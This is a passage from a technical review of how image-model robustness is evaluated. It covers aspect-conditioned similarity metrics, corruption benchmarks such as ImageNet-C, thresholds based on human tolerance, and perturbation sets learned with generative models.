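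p(3) = exp(s₁₂/τ) / (exp(s₁₂/τ) + exp(s₁₃/τ) + exp(s₂₃/τ))

The constant τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the prediction. If s₁₂ = 0.8, s₁₃ = 0.5, s₂₃ = 0.4 and τ = 0.1, the model gives image 3 a probability of about 94% and image 2 about 5%. Training brings these probabilities closer to the shares of the vote.

Adding 0.1 to all three similarities would leave every probability unchanged, so the votes can't show whether a similarity of 0.8 in colour is as close a match as 0.8 in pose. TPIPS adds a question to the comparison but doesn't fully solve the problem of units that affects LPIPS and DreamSim.

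The table shows how often each measure matched a randomly chosen rater's choice on the 2,000 test triplets. The general models scored each pair of images from 0 to 10 for the stated aspect.

| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4% |
| TPIPS | 64.7% |
| Human consensus | 67.5% |

The best general model scored 9.1 percentage points below human consensus, and fine-tuning on the votes reduced the gap to 2.8 points. Part of the original gap came from the scoring method. When Gemini 3.1 Pro saw all three pictures at once and answered the same question as the raters, it reached 62.0%.

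Another version of TPIPS compares activations layer by layer, as LPIPS does, but weights them differently for each aspect. Using the same weights for every aspect lowered its agreement from 63.8% to 59.8%. This fits Tversky's idea that the question changes how much each feature counts.

Wang and colleagues also apply TPIPS to a generated video in which the camera circles a teacup. The overall similarity to the first frame mostly follows the camera angle and a burst of sunshine. The cup-count score stays nearly constant, while the handle-position score changes sharply as the handle moves from right to left. The spoon-count score drops when the cup hides the spoon. Even a named aspect can be ambiguous, since this drop is correct for counting visible spoons but wrong for counting the spoons on the table.

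### What human consensus measures

The consensus figure is the sum of squared vote shares for each question, averaged over all questions. Like the human figure for BAPPS, it is lower than the score a measure would get by always picking the majority's choice, so TPIPS is more than 2.8 points below the best possible score on these votes.

The figure also overstates how often two different people agree, because the calculation can pair a person's vote with itself. When five people split four to one, six of the ten possible pairs agree, or 60%, but the squared vote shares sum to 68%. If every question had five votes, a consensus of 67.5% would mean that two different people agreed about 59% of the time. By that standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, and TPIPS agreed with them more often, presumably because it was better at picking the majority's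 choice.

TPIPS did worse on a second set of questions, which used the outputs of 17 image programs that it hadn't seen in training. People chose which of two outputs was closer to a reference in a stated respect. TPIPS agreed with them 79.3% of the time, ten points below consensus. Among systems without this training, the best measure that compared two images at a time reached 74.0%, and GPT-5.4 reached 77.9% when it saw all three images at once.

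### When the object affects the score

TPIPS can't completely separate an aspect from the identity of the object. When the aspect is the number of objects and the reference picture shows two ducks, it rates other pairs of ducks as more similar than pairs of other things. It still gives a much lower similarity score to a picture with a different number of ducks.

This error matters when an evaluator replaces two ducks with two cups. The distance would indicate some change in number even though the correct answer is still two, so a model that rightly kept its answer could appear too insensitive.

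When searching for similar photographs, Wang and colleagues take the similarity for the chosen aspect and subtract 0.3 times the overall similarity. This favours pictures that match in that aspect but otherwise look different. It may help match ducks with cups by number, but no single correction can suit both counting, where the kind of object shouldn't matter, and ripeness, where it should.

The training data have other limits. The pictures are synthetic and mostly attractive. AI models proposed the aspects, so the dataset may omit differences those models tend to miss.

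### Differences between people

Even when the aspect is named, people may judge it differently. Medin and colleagues describe research in which novices grouped physics problems by surface features, while experts grouped them by underlying principle. A panel of non-specialists may therefore be the wrong source of labels for pictures that require expert knowledge.

*CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger et al., 2026) adapted LPIPS to the judgments of people trying to recreate a picture with an image generator. Twenty participants each made ten attempts at each of ten target pictures and ranked the attempts by similarity to the target. Fitting only the final LPIPS weights to these rankings raised the rank correlation with people from 0.432 to 0.524. A stricter measure of whether the ranks themselves match rose from 0.60 to 0.68.

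The metric that Trinh and colleagues call personalised uses one set of weights for everybody. They suggest that some people may care more about colour and others about shape, but they didn't fit or test separate versions for each person. They also say they haven't directly tested whether the new weights work on unseen images. The result is decent evidence that LPIPS can adapt to a task, but we can learn little from it about how much people differ.

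### Differences between people and models

People and models may agree about which changes matter most but disagree about how much change is too much. *Would you still call this Dax?* investigated this with 90 objects. A third were familiar, a third combined familiar things (such as a boar and a toaster), and a third were entirely new. Thirty people gave 2,400 ratings, from 1 to 7, of whether an object and a changed version of it could have the same invented name.

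People and the five models tested ranked the types of change similarly. Removing parts, adding parts and deforming the shape lowered the ratings most, and the models' ratings correlated well with people's. But by the tenth of up to 20 steps, people's average ratings for removed parts and deformed shapes had fallen below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. The models kept the name where people rejected it, which is excessive invariance in a naming task. The correlations don't show this difference because they compare only the order of the ratings.

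Familiarity also affected people far more than models. By the last step, people rated entirely new objects about two points lower than familiar ones, while the models' ratings varied little across the categories. At the same severity setting, people may therefore still apply the original name to a chair but not to an object they have just seen for the first time.

Some of the gap may come from a tendency to agree with any statement. One model, Qwen2-VL, agreed in 30% of cases that two completely different objects could have the same name. All five models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were small or from earlier generations, so the gap may be a different size in the strongest current models.

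### When one general distance is enough

Wang and colleagues' results partly support the view that a general distance is good enough for most tests. The table uses the version of TPIPS that encodes each image separately, which was slightly less accurate on aspects than the version that processes both together.

| What people judged | Guessing | LPIPS | DreamSim | TPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New views of a scene, by aspect | 50% | 96.9% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
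| Odd one out, overall | 33.3% | 53.9% | 65.1% | 66.5% |
| Edited photographs, by aspect | 50% | 62.2% | 63.7% | 71.2% |
| Odd one out, by aspect | 33.3% | 46.2% | 50.5% | 64.1% |

For the new views, programs reconstructed a scene and showed it from another camera position. LPIPS did as well as TPIPS, probably because a poor reconstruction gets the geometry, sharpness and colour wrong together, so naming one of them adds little. DreamSim came close to TPIPS when people judged overall similarity, and did slightly better on its own NIGHTS test, at 96.2% against 94.0%. There is little reason to use TPIPS for such comparisons, since it needs much more computation.

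A general distance can also work if a perturbation family changes only one thing. If an evaluator dims a photograph in steps, any distance that grows with the dimming orders the steps correctly, though a panel must still decide when the answer changes. For label-preserving tests, the evaluator can keep every change too small for people to notice, which is safe for any task that doesn't need finer precision than human vision.

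General distances do much worse when a test mixes different kinds of change or deliberately alters one detail. The edited photographs come closest to such a test, because each edit was meant to change only one thing. LPIPS and DreamSim agreed with people on less than 64% of those comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

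## Hand-written image transformations and how far to push them

The easiest way to change one property of an image is to write a short program for it. The program is a function T(x, c) that takes an image x and a parameter c and returns a changed image. For brightness, c may be the amount added to every pixel value. For rotation it is an angle, for blur the width of the area over which the program averages, and for JPEG compression a quality setting. A fog program blends a random cloud pattern into the image, and c sets how thick the fog is. A list of such functions, with a range of c for each, is a perturbation family that anyone can reproduce, although choosing the ranges is hard.

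### ImageNet-C and what followed it

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known list, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs. Three types add noise, four blur the picture, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Noise, for example, can be harmless or destructive depending on its strength, so each type has five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every photograph.

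To score a classifier on one type c, they add up its error rates E at the five severities s and divide by the same sum for the older classifier AlexNet:

CE_c = Σ_s E_s,c / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet)

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 types. A relative version first subtracts each classifier's error rate on clean photographs. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 20% of clean photographs and 50% of foggy ones, and AlexNet is wrong on 43.5% and 80%. The corruption error is 50/80, or 63%, but the relative version is 30/36.5, or 82%, because the classifier already had much of its advantage over AlexNet on clean photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich saw this pattern in the classifiers of their day. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7% against AlexNet's 100%, but the relative scores had hardly improved.

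Large models train on pictures from the web, many of them already blurred, noisy or compressed, so a good score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a model can handle unfamiliar distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, one cuts it into bent vertical lines, and one covers it with stickers. They tuned the five intensities so that the accuracy of either people or a standard model falls gradually from almost perfect to chance.

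Other researchers had extended ImageNet-C earlier. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes one set of ten corruption types chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, another that accounts for scene depth, and a third that combines corruption types.

Newer benchmarks test vision-language models. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) uses 49 types of image transformation. Of these, 42 have three severities, and the other seven, such as flipping the picture, are either on or off. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 models with 19 types of corruption at five severities, and finds that mild corruption sometimes raises accuracy. Accuracy can also stay the same when many answers change, because some wrong answers become right while some right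 answers become wrong. The paper keeps only 849 of 4,000 candidate questions, favouring those on which three small models changed their answers under corruption. This makes differences between models easier to see, but the results can't be used to estimate how often corruption changes answers in ordinary use.

### The same setting can have different effects

Suppose a program adds 0.4 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a dark photograph, a car at 0.3 on a road at 0.1 becomes a car at 0.7 on a road at 0.5, and is easier to see. In a bright photograph, the same addition makes a car at 0.9 on a road at 0.7 disappear, because both values exceed 1 and the program cuts them off at white.

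Severity levels have the same problem, because each level is a parameter value that someone picked. Level 3 of one type needn't match level 3 of another, even for two kinds of noise. In *SwordBench* (2026), the accuracy of the vision model CLIP falls noticeably from level 3 for Gaussian noise but only from level 4 for shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor. The study leaves out level 5 of every type because the object is often no longer visible at that level.

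Less similar types of transformation differ more in their effects. Saxena and colleagues found that strong darkening lowered the scores of nine vision-language models on general questions about pictures by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while the mildest setting of a blur that imitates frosted glass lowered them by 8.1. The glass blur lowered scores more at its low setting than at its high one. A panel could check whether people also find the low setting harder.

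Some transformations change the correct answer. If the question is what colour the car is, a model may be right to change its answer when the colours are inverted. The same is true if the question is which object is on top and the picture is turned upside down. Saxena and colleagues treat the drops from both transformations (10.1 points for inverting colours and 10.3 for turning pictures upside down) as failures of the models. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) avoided this problem by leaving out zoom blur and motion blur, which can change what a picture means. Motion blur may make a parked car look as if it is moving.

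### Combined changes

Real photographs can be dark and snowy at once, and the two effects don't simply add up. Let darkening of strength d multiply a pixel value v by 1 − d, and let snow of opacity s blend the result with white. The new value is

(1 − s)(1 − d)v + s

For a pixel with v = 0.6, raising d from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the value by 0.12 without snow but by only 0.06 when s = 0.5, because the snow hides half of the darkening. Raising s from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.08 when d = 0 and 0.14 when d = 0.5, because a darker pixel is further from white.

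*Beyond Additive Composition* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in 200 photographs, using the same two increases. It also compared pictures in the latent space of an image generator. In one example, the sum of the separate shifts for haze and snow differed from the true combined shift by 33.0% of the combined shift's size. For haze and rain, the error was 35.7%. An evaluator therefore can't work out the severity of a combination from the severities of its parts.

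The number of tests grows quickly when corruptions are combined. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) combined four corruptions at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 settings. They then looked for the settings that reduced accuracy most for a given similarity to the original pictures. These settings used between one and four corruptions, and similarity didn't fall steadily as the number of corruptions rose. One of their two similarity measures for pictures was SSIM, so some failures on pictures rated as similar to the originals may involve changes that SSIM misses. Sui and colleagues apply one corruption at a time so that they can tell what caused a changed answer.

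### How the list of types shapes the average

The mean corruption error gives every corruption type the same weight, so a list with four kinds of blur and one kind of brightness change counts blur four times as heavily as brightness. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured how much types duplicate each other in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*. They trained one network on pictures with corruption A, an identical one on pictures with corruption B, and a third on clean pictures. If training on A helps with B almost as much as training on B does, and the reverse also holds, the types overlap.

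Suppose training on corruption B raises a network's robustness to B by 0.4, and training on corruption A raises its robustness to B by 0.3, a ratio of 0.75. If the corresponding ratio for robustness to A is 0.5, the overlap score is the average of the two ratios, 0.625. Identical corruptions score 1 and unrelated ones score 0. In ImageNet-C, the noises, blurs, pixelation and compression overlapped substantially.

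The table shows how this affects the corruption error (lower is better) of AugMix and ANT, two training methods designed to resist common corruptions. "Border" paints over the edges of the picture, and "obstruction" covers a square inside it.

| Classifier | Noise, blur and pixelation (8 types) | The other 7 types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
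| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |

ANT improves on the standard classifier by 21 points for the first group but by only 5 for the second. It does worse on border and obstruction, which don't overlap with anything in ImageNet-C. Over the 15 types, ANT averages 63.7 and AugMix 65.5, so ANT wins. AugMix would win if the first group had less than a third of the total weight instead of 8/15.

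*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) uses overlap scores to build more balanced lists of corruptions. This removes accidental double counting of similar corruptions, but weighting unrelated types equally is still a choice. A camera that often gets dirty and rarely overexposes needs a different weighted average from one that mostly overexposes.

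Any average can also hide a severe failure. InternVL3.5-14B, one of the models that Saxena and colleagues tested, lost at most one point under 88% of the low-severity settings, but 29.4 points under the worst of all 133 settings. Averaging over severities also loses information, because the ranking of classifiers can depend on severity, as Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) found in *CNS-Bench* using generated weather and style changes. They therefore also record each picture's failure point, the lowest severity at which a classifier misclassifies it.

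### A range based on what people tolerate

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed a less arbitrary way to decide how far to push a transformation. A model's answers should stay the same under any change that doesn't affect people's answers.

Hu and colleagues began with 50 transformations from ImageNet-C and a software library, and compared them with a published checklist of hazards in computer vision. The checklist covers problems with the light, the medium it travels through, the object, the camera and the algorithm. They removed entries that a single altered picture can't represent, such as those about timing, and kept 954 of 1,470. They counted a transformation as related to safety if it matched an entry, as defocus blur matches one about the camera's focus. Of the 50 transformations, 45 were related to safety, and 31 of those could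 vary continuously. Hu and colleagues tested eight, one for each checklist entry covered.

They then needed a scale that didn't depend on each program's parameters. Their visual-change measure combines two existing measures of image quality. VSNR is infinite when it predicts that people can't see the change. VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, with 1 for perfect quality and more than 1 for an improvement. The visual change from x to x′ is

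Δ_v(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1, and 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise

In the example photographs, a brightness change scores 0.507 and a strong defocus blur 0.985. The formula isn't suitable for rotations and other geometric changes, because VIF models a change as a weaker local signal plus added noise. The formula also counts any improvement to the image as no change, which would be wrong if the task were to judge how foggy a scene is.

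About 2,000 people recruited online labelled pictures as "car" or "not car". Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. For each transformation, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and changed pictures and collected five answers per picture. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

To estimate the human-tolerated range, the researchers sorted the pairs by visual change, divided the scale into equal intervals and smoothed the results. They then used a statistical test to find where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. They set a second threshold where people's answers differed from their answers on the originals more often than they did when the change was minimal. Both thresholds are far above a just noticeable difference, because people can see frost on a picture of a car well before it stops them from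 recognising the car.

| Transformation (ImageNet photographs) | Accuracy threshold | Consistency threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifted colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Random colour changes | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(The text of the paper gives slightly different values for brightness, 0.8 and 0.86.)

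The accuracy thresholds range from 0.48 to 0.98 across transformations, so the visual-change measure doesn't consistently track how easily people recognise a car either. Each transformation therefore needs its own experiment. The thresholds also depend on the dataset, and both frost thresholds fall to 0.61 on the tiny images of CIFAR-10.

The thresholds also depend on the size of the experiment, because a test with little data can miss a real drop in accuracy. Suppose people are right 95% of the time on the originals. With 100 answers in an interval, the test detects a drop only once accuracy falls to about 90%, but with 1,000 answers it can detect a fall to about 94%. A smaller panel would therefore tend to produce a wider "tolerated" range. Hu and colleagues found similar curves for random subsets with 60% of the pictures, which suggests that the choice of pictures matters little but doesn't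 remove this bias.

### Two requirements and 13 models

The thresholds lead to two requirements for a model. Correctness preservation requires the model to be at least as accurate on changed pictures within the range as on the originals. Prediction preservation requires it to keep its original answers within the range at least as often as it does after the smallest changes. This second requirement doesn't need correct labels. For frost, the first applies up to a visual change of 0.84 and the second up to 0.91.

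In a small example from the paper, ResNet-50 preserves correctness but not its predictions. It is right on one of three originals and two of six brightened versions, so its accuracy is 33% on both. It keeps its answer on all three of the least changed versions, but on only five of the six overall. The example also shows that people determine only the range of changes. The required accuracy is the model's own accuracy on the originals, so a poor classifier can pass if it is equally inaccurate on frosty pictures.

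None of the 13 image classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence, but at least for the larger photographs, this is weak evidence of a serious problem because the test was strict. To pass, a model's drop in accuracy plus 1.645 standard errors had to be zero or less, so a model that was exactly as accurate on noisy pictures as on clean ones would fail 95% of the time. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's accuracy at telling cars from other things fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a drop of 0.45 points with a standard error of 0.61, which gave a total of about 1.45. Some drops on CIFAR-10 were much larger, including one from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes.

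On ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-C's brightness levels go beyond what people tolerate, while its levels of Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost cover only part of the range people tolerate. Classifier rankings also differed between measures. On compressed CIFAR-10 pictures, one of seven classifiers ranked second on both the older benchmark and correctness preservation, but last on prediction preservation.

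*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, used 7,718 participants and 14 corruptions. Nine of these are also in the older ImageNet-C benchmark, which covers only 33% to 59% of the visual-change scale for them and has almost no pictures with mild Gaussian noise. The follow-up replaced the single threshold with accuracy averaged over the whole scale, from no change to complete destruction. It also found that four kinds of noise affected people's accuracy in much the same way, while most models did better relative to people on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise. One panel of people can therefore serve for several kinds of noise, but the models still need a separate test for each.

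### Whether human tolerance is the right standard

The argument for the human range is strongest for tasks that people do well, such as recognising a car ahead. If people can still see the car through the frost, the picture clearly contains enough information, and a model's failure to recognise it should count as an error. It is much less clear that a model's errors should be disregarded whenever people also fail.

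Models sometimes recognise distorted images better than people do. Li and colleagues tested 19 people in a laboratory and compared the best of them with the best of 58 models on each distortion. The two did about equally well on three of the six distortions, and the model did far better on stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Taking the best of so many models favours the models somewhat, but Shen and colleagues also found that three models beat average human accuracy on Gaussian noise once the visual change exceeded 0.85. Training on Li and colleagues' distortions raised one large model's accuracy on the sticker pictures from 24.6% to 67.4%. A test that stops at the human limit would therefore miss failures that developers could fix.

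Hu and colleagues can reply that they present human performance as a minimum, so evaluators can demand more. Some successes beyond the human range may also be unreliable. Li and colleagues think the best models probably use cues such as the background, and the models' mistakes overlapped only weakly to moderately with people's. A model that infers a car from the road around it may score well but miss a car in an unusual place.

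Part of the disagreement is about what the labelling oracle should treat as the correct answer. One option is what a person can see in the picture, which means a traffic light has no correct label once the fog hides it. The other is what was in front of the camera, so a red light is still labelled red however thick the fog is. The second definition matters more for driving, although the right response to thick fog may be to slow down instead of guessing the colour.

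The short viewing time is another weakness. The original labellers could look at the photographs for as long as they liked, but the panel had a fifth of a second, so the experiment measures what people can recognise at a glance. With more time, they might well have tolerated more frost. Hu and colleagues chose the short exposure to make the comparison with machines fairer, and a range that is too narrow at least avoids penalising a model for missing what people can't see. Gaziv and colleagues found that longer viewing hardly helped against deliberately chosen changes, but this may not hold for frost or blur. Li and colleagues gave people 2.5 seconds per picture.

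Some tasks require better performance than people, or this particular panel, can achieve. A driver-assistance system that warns of pedestrians the driver can't see is useful because it works outside the human range, and for medical scans a panel of untrained people isn't a meaningful standard. For ordinary photographs, a range measured for "car or not car" doesn't apply to "is the light red?", where a much smaller colour change can alter the answer. The thresholds are also averages over many pictures, so a small car in the distance may disappear well below 0.84 while a large one remains visible beyond it.

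Hu and colleagues accept that their data apply only to one task, one kind of picture and one transformation at a time, but they reply that new data are quick to collect. The 5,000 answers for each transformation took about 1,000 seconds of viewing time in total, far less than the time needed to label a training set. An evaluator could therefore repeat the experiment with the real question and a longer exposure, and check individual pictures near the threshold.

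## Perturbations learned from data and made with generative models

A short program can dim or blur a photograph, but there is no known formula for snow settling on a parked car, so an evaluator can learn such changes from example images. A generative model turns a code z, often a list of a few hundred numbers, into an image g(z). The evaluator changes the code slightly, from z to z + δ, and decodes the result into a new image, g(z + δ).

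Adding random noise to an image's pixels almost always gives a noisy picture, but slightly changing its latent code in a good generator usually gives another plausible picture, perhaps with the car turned slightly or the sky a little cloudier. Directions in the latent space aren't labeled, so an evaluator who wants to add snow, for example, has to find the direction that does so and check that it doesn't also change the color of a traffic light.

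### Why unlabelled data cannot name the directions

One might hope that a model trained on enough photographs would find a separate direction for each property by itself. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee this. They assume that every image comes from factors z₁, …, z_d that vary independently, so that p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). If there are at least two factors, infinitely many one-to-one functions f have both of these properties:

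- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere, so changing any one of the original factors changes all of the new ones.

Two Gaussian factors are enough to see why. Let z₁ be the colour of a traffic light, running from red (negative) to green (positive), and let z₂ be the brightness of the daylight. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

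a = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Each new factor has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. The joint density of the old factors, exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)/2π, depends only on z₁² + z₂², which equals a² + b², so the new factors have the same joint density.

We can then build a second generator that takes a and b, recovers z₁ = (a + b)/√2 and z₂ = (b − a)/√2, and runs the first generator on them. Both generators produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, so no collection of unlabelled photographs can show which one has the meaningful axes.

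The difference can affect the result of a test. Suppose the original photograph has z₁ = −0.5 and z₂ = 0, which is a red light in average daylight. Raising z₂ by 1 brightens the day and leaves the lamp red. An evaluator with the second generator might raise a by 1, thinking it controls the daylight. This moves z₁ up by 0.71, to 0.21, and z₂ down by 0.71. The scene gets darker and the lamp turns green, so a model that correctly changes its answer looks oversensitive.

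The Gaussian case is easy because a round distribution looks the same after any rotation. Rotating a uniform distribution on a square would turn the square into a diamond, but the theorem still covers uniform factors because one can stretch each factor into a Gaussian, rotate, and squeeze the results back into the square.

Real images may have structure that a well-chosen model can exploit, so the theorem doesn't rule out success in practice. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of simple images, using six methods, each with six settings and 50 random starts. The setting and the random start seemed to matter more than the method, and they couldn't pick out the good models without labels. Those models are small by current standards, but the theorem doesn't depend on a model's size. Many newer image generators learn from captions, so they don't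 rely on unlabelled data alone.

A little extra information is enough to choose between (z₁, z₂) and (a, b) in the example. Two photographs of the same junction, taken just before and just after a cloud passes, have the same z₁ but differ in z₂, a and b. The pair therefore rules out a and b as separate controls. Labels for the lamp's colour and captions that mention a green light also work, because the colour depends only on z₁. In each case, someone decides which property matters by choosing what to photograph, label or describe.

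### Learning a perturbation set from pairs

Wong and Kolter learn from pairs in which x̃ is a changed version of x. Their learned set is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

This generator takes the original image as well as the code, so the code only has to describe the change. They give two conditions for a good set, where d is a distance between images and δ is a chosen threshold.

The necessary subset condition requires S(x) to contain a close approximation of the real perturbed input x̃, meaning some x′ in S(x) with d(x′, x̃) < δ. This matters when searching the set for the most damaging change.

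When the evaluator draws codes at random, the sufficient likelihood condition requires the real changed version x̃ to have an average probability density of at least δ. The condition matters for random tests and for generating extra training data, because a set could contain the right picture even though random draws almost never produce it.

They train the set with a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three networks.

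1. The encoder sees both images in a pair and outputs a normal distribution over codes.
2. The prior network sees only the original and outputs its own normal distribution over codes.
3. The decoder takes the original and a code drawn from the encoder's distribution, and tries to reproduce the changed image.

Training reduces the decoder's squared error plus a penalty for any difference between the two distributions. The penalty is necessary because an evaluator using the set doesn't have the changed image. The evaluator has to search around the centre that the prior network predicts, so the codes for real changes must lie near that centre. Wong and Kolter prove that both conditions hold when training makes the error and the penalty small enough, though real networks don't reach the theoretical limits.

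The table shows the mean squared pixel difference between a real changed image and three members of its learned set: the closest and farthest that a search found, and an average one.

| Images and changes | Closest | Average | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, rotated, resized and moved | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures with 12 corruptions | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Real scenes under 25 kinds of lighting | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

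The learned sets come close to the real corruptions and lighting, but that closeness is measured only by a norm distance, which has the usual weaknesses. Switching the traffic light from red to green in the 224 by 224 pixel photograph gives a mean squared difference of about 0.0006, with values scaled from 0 to 1. If the errors in the table use the same scale, that is a tenth of the smallest lighting error. A lighting set learned from street scenes could therefore switch traffic lights at random and have almost the same error.

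Neither condition limits what else the set contains. A set of all possible images would satisfy the necessary subset condition. Training doesn't limit the set either, because it controls averages. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that is zero except for a narrow spike. If the spike is 100 high and extends 1/10,000 to each side, the function's average is below 0.01, but a search for its largest value could still find 100. They therefore report the distance to the farthest member, but point out that a large distance isn't always a fault. Any set of rotations has to include images that differ greatly from a given rotated digit.

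The choice of ε also affects which perturbations the set includes. They set it to the largest code length among held-out pairs, measured in standard deviations from the prior's centre, so one unusual pair can determine the size of the set. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions this gave ε = 28, although half of the real corruptions had codes shorter than 3.9.

Code length isn't a good measure of severity here. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out frost, fog and snow. Increasing the radius therefore adds new kinds of change as well as stronger versions of the old ones.

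Training a classifier on the worst cases in the learned set improved accuracy on CIFAR-10. Against a search over all codes up to length 3.9, this classifier was 66.1% accurate, compared with 37.2% for one trained directly on the corrupted pictures. This comparison favours the first classifier because its training and the test used the same learned set. On ordinary corrupted pictures, which didn't come from the generator, it scored 90.3%, compared with 87.7% for the other. This smaller gain is better evidence that the set resembles real corruptions.

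The results were mixed for lighting, where the task was to label the material at each point in a scene, such as fabric or plastic. Training on the worst cases in the learned set raised worst-case accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4%. But accuracy on the real lighting changes was 41.7%, below the 45.2% from training directly on the real photographs.

### Sliders that start from text

Collecting pairs takes effort, and text-to-image models offer an easier way to specify a direction of change, by describing it in a prompt. But if an evaluator asks for a picture of a dog and then for a dog in heavy snow, the second picture may show a different dog in a different pose, and the two prompts give no intermediate amounts of snow. Dünkel and colleagues address both problems in three steps.

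1. For each of 100 ImageNet categories, they tune the text input of the image generator Stable Diffusion so that its pictures look more like ImageNet photographs.
2. For each category and each type of change, they train a small set of additions to the generator's weights. These push the output from "a picture of a dog" towards "a picture of a dog in heavy snow".
3. They multiply the additions by a severity s and generate pictures from the same random start, with s going from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5.

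The additions are inactive for the first quarter of the generation process, when the layout takes shape, so the dog mostly keeps its position and outline. The 14 shifts are eight styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six outdoor conditions: snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. Each combination of category and shift has its own slider, and training all 1,400 took about 2,000 hours of processor time.

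The benchmark covers more than 40 classifiers. The table shows the accuracy of three of them, averaged over all the shifts.

| Classifier | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 | Average over six levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, base size | 93% | 92% | 85% | 79% | 89% |
| CLIP, large size | 87% | 87% | 85% | 82% | 86% |
| Vision transformer, base size | 87% | 86% | 77% | 69% | 81% |

ConvNeXt starts six points ahead of CLIP and finishes three points behind, though ConvNeXt's average is higher. CLIP and the vision transformer start level but end 13 points apart. The comparison may favour CLIP because the benchmark uses CLIP to help decide which pictures to keep.

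How architectures rank also depends on the type of shift. For painting style, the vision transformer beats the other architectures at low severity but falls behind at high severity, while the order stays the same for cartoon style.

Classifier failures accumulate gradually as snow increases, but many failures on cartoon-style images first occur at severity s = 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may start to answer "comic book", which is also an ImageNet category. That answer is a mistake if the task is to name the animal, though it is a reasonable description of the kind of picture.

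In a small study, people could clearly identify the shift in only 24% of pictures at severity s = 1, 49% at 1.5 and 84% at 2.5. Stable accuracy up to s = 1 is weak evidence that a classifier can handle snow, since most of those pictures show no obvious shift. Raising s by 0.5 also doesn't always strengthen the shift. An automatic measure of how well the picture matched the shift's description rose in only 73% of these steps.

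Results on generated weather may not carry over to real weather. A classifier trained on real photographs of ten kinds of object stayed at about 95% accuracy on generated weather up to s = 1.5, but scored 70% on real snow, 66% on real rain and 63% on real fog. Dünkel and colleagues attribute part of the gap to differences in the quality and size of the real photographs. This is plausible, and the fog result rests on only 24 photographs, but the generated weather may simply be easier to classify.

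The evidence that the pictures contain useful information about changes in style is better. Retraining a classifier on a mixture of generated pictures and ImageNet photographs raised its accuracy from 27% to 38% on a separate collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

### What a filter removes

At high severity, a slider can destroy the object it was meant to preserve. In a labelled sample of snow and cartoon images, 2,966 showed the right category at s = 0, but only 2,110 of their counterparts at s = 2.5 still did, a loss of 29%. The benchmark therefore needs a filter to remove images that no longer show the right category, since it would be unfair to penalize a classifier for getting them wrong.

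A common filter uses CLIP to measure how well a picture matches the text "a picture of a dog". Dünkel and colleagues combine four tests. Two compare the picture with text, which omits the shift in one test and includes it in the other ("a dog in heavy snow"). The other two use CLIP and another vision network, DINOv2, to compare the picture with its unshifted version. Their filter removes a picture if two of the four tests flag it.

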